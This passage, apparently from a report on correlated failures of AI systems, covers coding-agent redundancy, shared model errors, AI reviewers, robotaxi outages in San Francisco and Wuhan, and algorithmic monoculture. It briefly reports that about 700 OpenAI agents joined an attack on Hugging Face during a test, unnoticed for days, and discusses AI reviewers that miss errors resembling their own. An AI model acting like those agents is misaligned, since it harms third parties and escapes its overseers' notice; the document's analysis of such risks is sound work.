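Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They asked each of 23 models, running in one of five coding agents, to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

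Using different coding agents did little to reduce shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different agents.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than one needed to contain them. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

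Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues conclude that redundancy is useful even when failures coincide. However, voting cut failures by a factor of only three, compared with 17 for the students' programs. Three AI-written programs voting together therefore failed more often than three student programs, even though a single AI-written program failed less often than a single student program.

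One widespread mistake accounts for most of that difference, so another specification might give a very different result. This specification has also been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same published solutions.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and discarded the programs that failed basic checks. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

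On this evidence, using a different model adds some independence, but less than half of what a buyer might hope for. Rewording the instructions added almost none, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, than on ordinary ones. A second system may therefore be least useful to an insurer on unusual claims, even though those are presumably the main reason to want one.

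Less correlation between errors doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Groups of five programs from a single model reached a reliability of 0.94, higher than the mixed groups, probably because more of the single-model groups came from the strongest models.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two AI systems can both be wrong about an insurance claim in different ways. One might refuse it while the other pays too much, and the disagreement would alert the insurer, but if both wrongly refuse it, the insurer would see no sign of a problem. Multiple-choice tests can distinguish different errors from identical ones because they record which wrong answer each model chose.

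*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more. Larger and more accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. An insurer that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make similar errors.

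Some of this agreement has a harmless explanation. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong answers plausible, and one is often more tempting than the rest. Students who have never met also choose the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Without the adjustment, good models would always look alike, since two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions. The measure has the form

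similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The similarity score is 0 if two models agree as often as expected from their accuracy, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%, or about 1.3% of all questions, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 14.7/34.7, or 0.42.

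The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as partly agreeing even if they choose different ones. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

### How much agreement to expect

Both papers compare agreement with a baseline that treats every question as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* objects that this choice can decide the result. (Nikhil Garg is a co-author of both that paper and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.)

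Suppose an insurer tests two systems on 100 old claims, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each system is right on 90% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each system is right on 70 claims in total.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected from accuracy alone** | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| **Expected from accuracy and difficulty** | 53 | 13 | 34 |
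| **Average result of the test** | 53 | 13 | 34 |

The two systems agree on 66 claims. An analyst who considers only the systems' accuracy would expect them to agree on 58, calculate a similarity of 0.19 and conclude that they make similar errors. Accounting for the difficulty of the claims as well raises the expected agreement to 66, so the observed agreement is not unusual.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found the same effect in real models when it reanalysed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 questions and those of 451 models to about 12,000. Once the baseline included the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

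This result is not reassuring, because nobody knows how hard the questions really are, and the analysis estimates their difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same wrong rule about frozen pipes, all of them would fail the questions on that topic. The analysis would then class those questions as hard and treat the failures as expected, so it would miss the shared fault.

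When the paper's analysis of the first dataset included only OpenAI's models, their errors hardly seemed correlated. Adding other companies' models showed that some questions that had looked hard were hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlation appeared. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

The paper therefore leaves open whether the 72 models are nearly independent or too alike for anyone to tell. It reaches a firmer conclusion about the 451 models, most of which have open weights. They form two clusters that correspond to model families and developers better than to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, which the paper takes as evidence of some real monoculture.

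An insurer that only wants to know how many errors will get past both systems can ignore the dispute, because the answer in the example is 13 in 100 under either baseline. The baseline matters when the insurer considers buying a different second system. A different system won't help much if the 50 claims are hard for any model, but one with different training might help if they are hard because both current models learned from the same misleading web pages.

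### Whether better models err more alike

If errors become more similar as models improve, the leading models will be poor backups for each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* looks for this trend in trading decisions. The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in the recent price trend, the volatility, the views of analysts and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the trades.

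Some agreement in such a test is desirable, because every competent trader should buy an asset worth $120 that sells for $100. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model's trades followed the gap between value and price, and removed that part. They then compared the models on what was left, such as a tendency to buy whenever prices have been rising.

These leftovers were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. The pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider together accounted for 47% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on how capability was measured. A shared provider on its own made no clear difference. Averaging the trades of many models could reduce the variance of the leftovers only to about half that of a single model. By the formula for the effective number of systems, these models are therefore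 equivalent to at most about two independent ones, however many are used.

Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only three or four pairs share a provider, too few to show that the provider doesn't matter. The leftovers also aren't necessarily errors, since two good traders may both have sound reasons to respond to a trend.

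Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code. The failures of their stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, and the pairs with the most similar failures were pairs of weak models. Perhaps weak models all make the same simple mistakes, while the mistakes that stronger models still make vary more from model to model. The trend towards similar errors may therefore hold for only some kinds of work, and an insurer can't infer from either study that it holds for claims.

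*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* also gives results for individual models in its market simulation, where false commentary raised the pricing error to several times its baseline. Each market ran for 100 rounds, during which the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In every round, the AI traders read eight comments, which were either neutral or falsely called the displayed value too high. The table covers markets with only AI traders.

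| Model | Trades in the right direction, neutral commentary | Trades in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 100% | 68% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 100% | 54% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst, perhaps because it more faithfully followed the comments' instruction to trade on the lower value. Three models with three runs per condition are too few to establish a pattern. The simulation also did not mix different models in one market, but the commentary misled each of the three on its own, which suggests that mixing them would have offered limited protection against it.

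### When one model reviews another

A deployer may use a second model to check the first one's work instead of voting with it. An error then gets through if the first model makes it and the second misses it. Ghanem writes the probability of this as

P(error gets through) = error rate × miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the reviewing model tends to miss errors in the same kinds of case where the first model makes them. Suppose the insurer's system gets ten of 1,000 claims wrong each day, and the AI reviewer misses 20% of errors that testers plant independently. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, two wrong decisions would get through each day, or 0.2% of claims. If the reviewer misses 60% of the system's own errors, six get through, or 0.6%. The covariance is the difference between these rates, 0.4 percentage points, which is twice the rate the insurer would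 have expected.

Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. A reviewer that learned from the same insecure code might well accept those errors, though Ghanem offers no new measurements of pairs like this.

Goel and colleagues found that AI models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If an insurer had its current model grade several vendors' products, the grades could favour the product that errs most like that model and would therefore be the least useful backup.

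The research vendor inserted the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, so the automated reviewer's high score also doesn't show how many the reviewer would catch if the agent had come up with them itself.

Still, the least similar reviewer isn't always the best. A weak model with unrelated errors might miss 70% of the system's mistakes, which is worse than the 60% in the example. The insurer should choose the reviewer that catches the largest share of its system's errors, which it can measure on old claims where it knows the right decision.

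### Whether people come to share the errors

A human reviewer is most useful when her errors differ from the system's. Regular use of AI might gradually erase that difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looks for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the result. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts their correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

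The correlation of 0.77 is less striking than it seems, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. If two people chose between forecasts of 40% and 60% by tossing separate coins, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts were unrelated. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people on the same questions, using the same definition of error.

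To test whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The combined human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the correct outcomes. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence.

This is weak evidence that people are immune. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users were considerably more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. A claims handler who has always found the system to be right has much more reason to defer to it.

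Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models went wrong. On questions from before ChatGPT, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points on average, and their biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subject areas are too few to be sure, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, though that could be due to chance.

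If the inference is right, a handler may share some of the system's errors without having used it. Deciding a claim before seeing the system's proposal would protect her from automation bias, but not from a misconception that she and the model both learned from the same sources.

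## Shared failures in practice and the limits of human backup

Even a person whose errors have nothing in common with the system's can handle only one case at a time. A deployer that leaves most decisions to a system needs few people on an ordinary day, and it usually bases their number on how often the system has needed help in the past. That number is enough if requests for help arrive independently. But if a common cause makes the system need help everywhere at once, requests can build up much faster than the deployer can add staff. The clearest examples so far come from driverless taxis (robotaxis), because one that is waiting for help may block a street.

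### A fleet with seventy assistants

Suppose a company runs 3,000 robotaxis and has 70 remote assistants on duty to answer the vehicles' requests. Each request takes a minute, so the assistants can handle 4,200 an hour. On a normal day each vehicle sends one request an hour, so the assistants receive 3,000 an hour and are busy 71% of the time.

If the requests are independent, this is a comfortable margin. When their lengths vary around an average of one minute, a standard queueing formula predicts that only about one request in 200 has to wait, and the average wait for those requests is about three seconds.

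Now suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights in one city, and each vehicle in a third of the fleet starts sending a request every five minutes. Those 1,000 vehicles send 12,000 requests an hour, and the rest of the fleet still sends 2,000. Demand is 14,000 an hour, and the queue grows by 9,800 an hour.

| Vehicles that ask every five minutes | Requests an hour | Assistants needed to keep up | Growth of the queue per hour |
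|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3,000 | 50 | None |
| **100** | 4,100 | 69 | None |
| **300** | 6,300 | 105 | 2,100 |
| **1,000** | 14,000 | 234 | 9,800 |

The queue starts to grow once about 110 vehicles, or less than 4% of the fleet, are in difficulty at the same time. The timing of requests matters more than their total number. An hour of the power cut adds 11,000 requests. The assistants could keep up if these were spread over a day, because they would add 458 an hour and the assistants have room for 1,200 more than usual. When they all arrive within one hour, they leave a backlog that takes over eight hours to clear, even if the lights come back on as soon as the hour ends.

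The example exaggerates in one respect, because a vehicle waiting for an answer has no reason to send new requests. Suppose instead that each vehicle waits for its answer, then drives for five minutes in the dark city, or an hour elsewhere, before its next request. The queue then stops growing when an answer takes about 17.5 minutes. At that point, about 780 of the 1,000 vehicles in the dark city are waiting at any moment. About 450 of the 2,000 vehicles in places where the lights work are also waiting because they depend on the same assistants, so sharing human backup can spread a failure from one city to another.

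As with the hundred insurers earlier, the worst case requires both heavy reliance and a common cause. An insurer that passes complicated claims to a small team can likewise receive more than the team can handle at once after a storm, though claims can wait until the next day, unlike a vehicle in the middle of a junction.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of vehicles in the city. The vehicles drive themselves but can send a request to a remote assistant in ambiguous situations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants answer specific questions but do not watch or steer the vehicles, and that the driving software can reject their advice.

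The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes requested a person's confirmation first. These requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Some vehicles waited for late answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and directed its vehicles to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves.

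Two filings with California's utilities regulator describe the day in more detail. Waymo (2026) is the company's own account, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **12:00 pm** | The first traffic lights go dark. By Waymo's account, its vehicles have no notable trouble for several hours. |
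| **2:20 pm** | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic. |
| **About 3 pm** | Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline for emergency services. |
| **About 5 pm** | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume. |
| **5:14 pm** | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo vehicle blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
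| **5:55 pm** | Waymo suspends its service. |
| **6–8 pm** | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless vehicles. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, about two per vehicle, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96% of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and in at least 63, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. It has not disclosed how long the stops lasted.

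Timing seems to have been a large part of the problem. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer, 70 assistants could have handled them all in an hour and 40 minutes. The vehicles ran into serious trouble only after the traffic lights had been dark for five hours, when the requests bunched together. Nightfall or heavier traffic may have lowered the software's confidence, but Waymo has not explained the timing of the surge.

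City dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The power cut had raised emergency calls to the city by about 40% and calls for the fire department by 58%, so firefighters already had far more work than usual when they had to move robotaxis. Waymo's human backup could not keep up, and the city's responders had to fill in. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the vehicles, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

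It is hard to establish how much harm the vehicles did. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it acknowledges that the vehicles' effects are difficult to separate from those of the power cut. The count is also probably too low, because city staff had more urgent work than recording every stopped robotaxi.

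### Why seventy people were not enough

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. It has not said how many were on duty on the night of the power cut.

Waymo explained how it sets this number in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven makers of driverless vehicles. The company says it combines records of requests by city and time of day with forecasts of trips. This is a sensible way to prepare for predictable busy periods, such as Friday evenings. But a forecast based on ordinary days assumes that vehicles mostly run into difficulties independently, and a power cut causes difficulties for many of them at once.

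Two other details in the letter show how the margin could look larger than it was. Most requests resolve themselves before an assistant answers, and an exchange typically lasts only seconds, so the real assistants may have been less busy on a normal day than those in the example. Each request can also go only to an assistant with the right certification, so well under 70 people may have been able to answer questions about dark signals.

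Philip Koopman, a driverless-vehicle safety expert, told Fortune that the vehicles' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many robotaxis at once, and argued that it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo's incident manager told a city hearing in March that the company had waited so that passengers could finish their trips. That explains only part of the delay, since a company can refuse new bookings without cancelling trips in progress. In the hypothetical fleet, the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension would add about 9,000 requests to the queue.

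However, an earlier suspension would not have cleared the streets at once, because a robotaxi that is out of service still occupies a lane until it can park. The city received most of its reports after 6 pm, when the service had already stopped.

The way requests were sorted and assigned may also have contributed to the delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that doing this poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. Pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant first answers the vehicle at the back of such a line, the line stays stuck. Smith presents this as speculation, but Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

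CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, a mobile network failure that cut the vehicles off from their base. Waymo's account does not mention this. It describes assistants who answered late, which implies that at least some connections worked. The cause matters because adding assistants can shorten a queue but can't help vehicles that have lost their connection.

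Smith also questions how autonomous such a vehicle is. He says a vehicle that merely pauses in a traffic lane until someone answers, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the scale for cars mentioned earlier, which still relies on a person to take over, rather than at level 4. If so, Waymo relied on its software less than it appeared to, and this became visible only when the people answering its vehicles were too busy.

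### Fewer requests instead of more assistants

To keep up with 14,000 requests an hour, the hypothetical company would need 164 more assistants on every shift, and on most days they would have nothing to do. Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that vehicles there need fewer confirmations to cross dark junctions and, Waymo writes, can navigate "more decisively". It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner.

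If the 1,000 vehicles in the example sent a request every 30 minutes instead of every five, total demand would fall from 14,000 an hour to 4,000, which the existing 70 assistants could just handle. Waymo says that it adopted the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and that they no longer suited the size of its fleet.

The remedy also increases reliance on the software in exactly the situations where it used to request a human check. Whether that is dangerous depends on how often the assistants prevented a mistake. Waymo has not published this, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed a formality or a useful check. If the checks prevented even a few collisions, the change may reduce traffic jams but lead to an occasional crash.

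Such crashes could also be correlated, because all the vehicles run the same software. If someone marks the wrong region, every vehicle there will act on the error. People can see that something is wrong when a robotaxi stops, but when one crosses without enough caution, the problem stays hidden until another car is in the way.

But the assistants also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle had relied on incorrect information from an assistant when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice. None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often their assistants intervene, so it is impossible to say whether the assistants prevent more errors than they cause.

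Experts disagree about how much robotaxis should rely on people. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the vehicles safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

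Both could be right, for different emergencies. Reducing requests is a good solution when the software can work without help, as it evidently did at most of the 7,000 dark signals. After an earthquake, which Koopman wants companies to show they can handle, vehicles might encounter collapsed walls and closed bridges. Information about the power outage would then help very little, and the vehicles would again need many people to assist them.

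There has been no clear test of the remedy. On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor, who cites reports that the manual overrides emergency workers use to move a vehicle did not work as designed. Nobody has publicly established why the vehicles got stuck, and a crowd poses different problems from a dark traffic light, so the episode provides little evidence about the changes made after December. It does suggest that fixing one common cause leaves others in place.

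### A hundred vehicles at once in Wuhan

The problems in San Francisco built up over an afternoon. In Wuhan, China, many robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road at about the same time on the evening of 31 March 2026.

The police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and reported no injuries. They attributed the event to a "system failure" while the investigation continued, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A traffic police officer said that at least 100 vehicles were affected and that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers did not dare to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers stayed in their vehicles for nearly two hours.

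The police did not say which system failed, and Baidu had not commented on the cause by the end of April. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states that the vehicles lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. The commentary cites no source for this, so it is weak evidence.

If that account is correct, the safety rule blocked roads by stopping vehicles that had lost their connection. Stopping may be the least dangerous choice for one such vehicle, but it is a poor choice for a hundred of them on a city's main roads. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions with the stopped vehicles.

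The human backup also failed differently. Waymo's assistants could answer the vehicles, but too slowly. In Wuhan, if the connection was gone, no number of assistants could have restarted a vehicle, so passengers needed someone to come to them. One passenger said the emergency button repeatedly cut him off and he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The July commentary reports that traffic police eventually rescued people.

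For a failure like this, letting vehicles make more decisions themselves looks like the better remedy. According to the same commentary, a draft national standard completed in June requires driving software to manage by itself when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. Aurora (2026), an American maker of driverless trucks, describes a design in which a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway.

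The official response reportedly affected companies other than Baidu. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources, said that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles and that companies could not enlarge their fleets, begin new tests or move into new cities. It also said that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*).

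Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said that their existing services were running normally. Their vehicles did not have Baidu's fault, but the reported freeze on permits applied to them too because they had the same regulator. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that authorisations were in force again. Baidu's service reportedly returned to three districts of Wuhan at the beginning of August, after about four months. The vehicles had blocked the roads for one evening, but anyone in Wuhan who had come to depend on them needed another way to travel until then.

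A regulator can also withdraw part of a service. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on all California freeways in November 2026, on the order of the state's vehicle authority, after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". The encounters took place on one highway, but the vehicles share their software, so it was reasonable to suspect all of them.

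### Outages and withdrawals at shared providers

A robotaxi company can hire its own assistants, but an organisation that rents computing power or an AI model has to wait for the provider's staff to fix the service when it fails.

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in the system that manages network addresses at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, made a widely used database unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. Customers including Snapchat and the AI search engine Perplexity lost service. According to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database recovered in less than three hours, but new virtual servers did not start normally again until about 14 hours after the outage began.

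Part of this delay came from a queue like the one in the robotaxi example. During the outage, the software that keeps track of Amazon's physical machines had lost contact with many of them. When the database came back, the software tried to re-register so many machines at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually restored the software by slowing down new requests and restarting parts of it. Customers who kept copies of their data in another region could use those, though they lagged behind the originals, while other customers had to wait.

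A backup can also be too small when only one customer loses access. In June 2025, Windsurf, a maker of AI tools for programmers, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf turned to other companies that host the same models, but they did not have enough capacity for all its users. Windsurf removed the models from its free plan and let people connect their own Anthropic accounts. Direct access returned in July, after another company had bought Windsurf.

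Windsurf's users could also switch to a rival model, and the firm offered a discount on one of Google's. One firm can switch fairly easily, but if a provider withdrew a popular model from everyone, thousands of deployers would try to switch on the same day. The hosts and rivals that lacked the capacity to serve Windsurf's users alone would then have to serve them all.

An AI provider's own agents can fail together too, and people may then not know that they need to step in. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

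## Why deployers choose the same system and who bears the risk

The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco all belonged to one company, but a hundred insurers choose their AI systems separately. They may still all choose the same one, even though none of them wants to fail on the same day as the others, because whatever makes a system attractive to one insurer usually makes it attractive to the rest.

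### What draws deployers to one system

The most obvious reason deployers choose the same system is its accuracy. If every insurer tests the available systems on its old claims, most will probably find that the same one does best. A widely used system is often cheaper too, since its supplier can spread development costs over many customers. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) observe that few companies or state agencies have the technical capacity to build their own automated decision systems, and that many of them rush to the same private providers.

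A popular system is also easier to adopt. The vendor of an insurer's policy database will presumably write a connector for the most common claims system first, and new employees may know that system from their last job.

Finally, choosing the system that others use protects a manager's career, though unlike accuracy, this does nothing for customers. If she picks a little-known system and hers is the only company where things go wrong, she will have to explain the choice. If the same system fails at all hundred insurers, she can point to the other ninety-nine. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) includes this kind of career pressure in a model of financial markets. In the model, each institution that adopts AI makes adoption more attractive to the rest, so a gradual rise in the pressure can suddenly shift the market from a mix of methods to a monoculture.

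### How concentrated the use of AI is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if all hundred insurers use one system and 0.01 if each has its own. If 60 use one system and 40 use another, it is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The result depends on what one counts. If those two systems are models underlying a hundred vendors' products, the index is 0.52 for models but 0.01 for vendors.

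For AI, such an index requires data on how many decisions each model makes or influences. Creel and Hellman cite a much cruder figure. In 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, screened job candidates with the same automated system, HireVue. If exactly a third used it, and every company used one screener for the same number of decisions, the index could be from about 0.12 to 0.56, depending on what the other companies used. The figure also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to concentration today.

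Adoption figures don't show how many people or organisations would lose their AI system if one model failed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that in some countries over half the population uses AI. These figures show only that reliance on AI is widespread.

### When a better ranking leads to worse hires

A shared system can make results worse even if it never malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this for two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, each taking the candidate it ranks highest among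 those left.

Suppose two insurers each need a claims handler and there are three candidates. Ana is excellent and the other two are equally ordinary. Each insurer's own evaluator ranks Ana first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The evaluators and the algorithm put the other two candidates in random order.

If both insurers use their own evaluators, the one that hires first gets Ana 60% of the time. Otherwise it takes one of the ordinary candidates, and the second insurer chooses between Ana and the other one. Its evaluator prefers Ana 70% of the time: the 60% when she is first, plus half of the 20% when she is second, because the candidate ranked above her may already be gone. The chance that one of the insurers hires her is therefore

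60% + 40% × 70% = 88%.

If both insurers use the algorithm, one of them hires Ana unless it ranks her third, so the chance that she is hired is only 85%. The table shows a single insurer's chance of hiring Ana, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | The other insurer uses its own evaluator | The other insurer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses its own evaluator** | 44% | 40.5% |
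| **Uses the algorithm** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each insurer has a better chance with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get a 42.5% chance each, although each would have had 44% if neither had. The total is highest, at 91%, when one insurer uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator.

The algorithm helps the insurer that hires first. But when its ranking leads that insurer to overlook Ana, a second insurer using the same ranking hires her only 50% of the time, compared with 70% if it uses its own evaluator. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

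In this example, the insurers fall into the trap only if the algorithm ranks Ana first between about 67% and 76% of the time. If it is less accurate than that but still better than the evaluators, only one insurer will want it. If it is more accurate, both insurers gain when both adopt it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for evaluators of any accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than that ranking's runner-up. The firm that hires second therefore has a reason to want an independent ranking. Second, that firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

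The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather use its own evaluator. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm, so at some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good for the firm. At that accuracy, a firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival gave up the algorithm too, so both firms would be better off without it. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, and that small increase is enough to make both firms adopt it. In the example, the two options are equally good when the algorithm is 66.7% accurate. If both insurers use it, each has a 41.7% chance of getting Ana, compared with 44% if neither does.

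The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's payoff is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect. Under another, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. But they also construct cases in which bad hires cost more than they earn, and the shared algorithm turns an overall gain into a loss.

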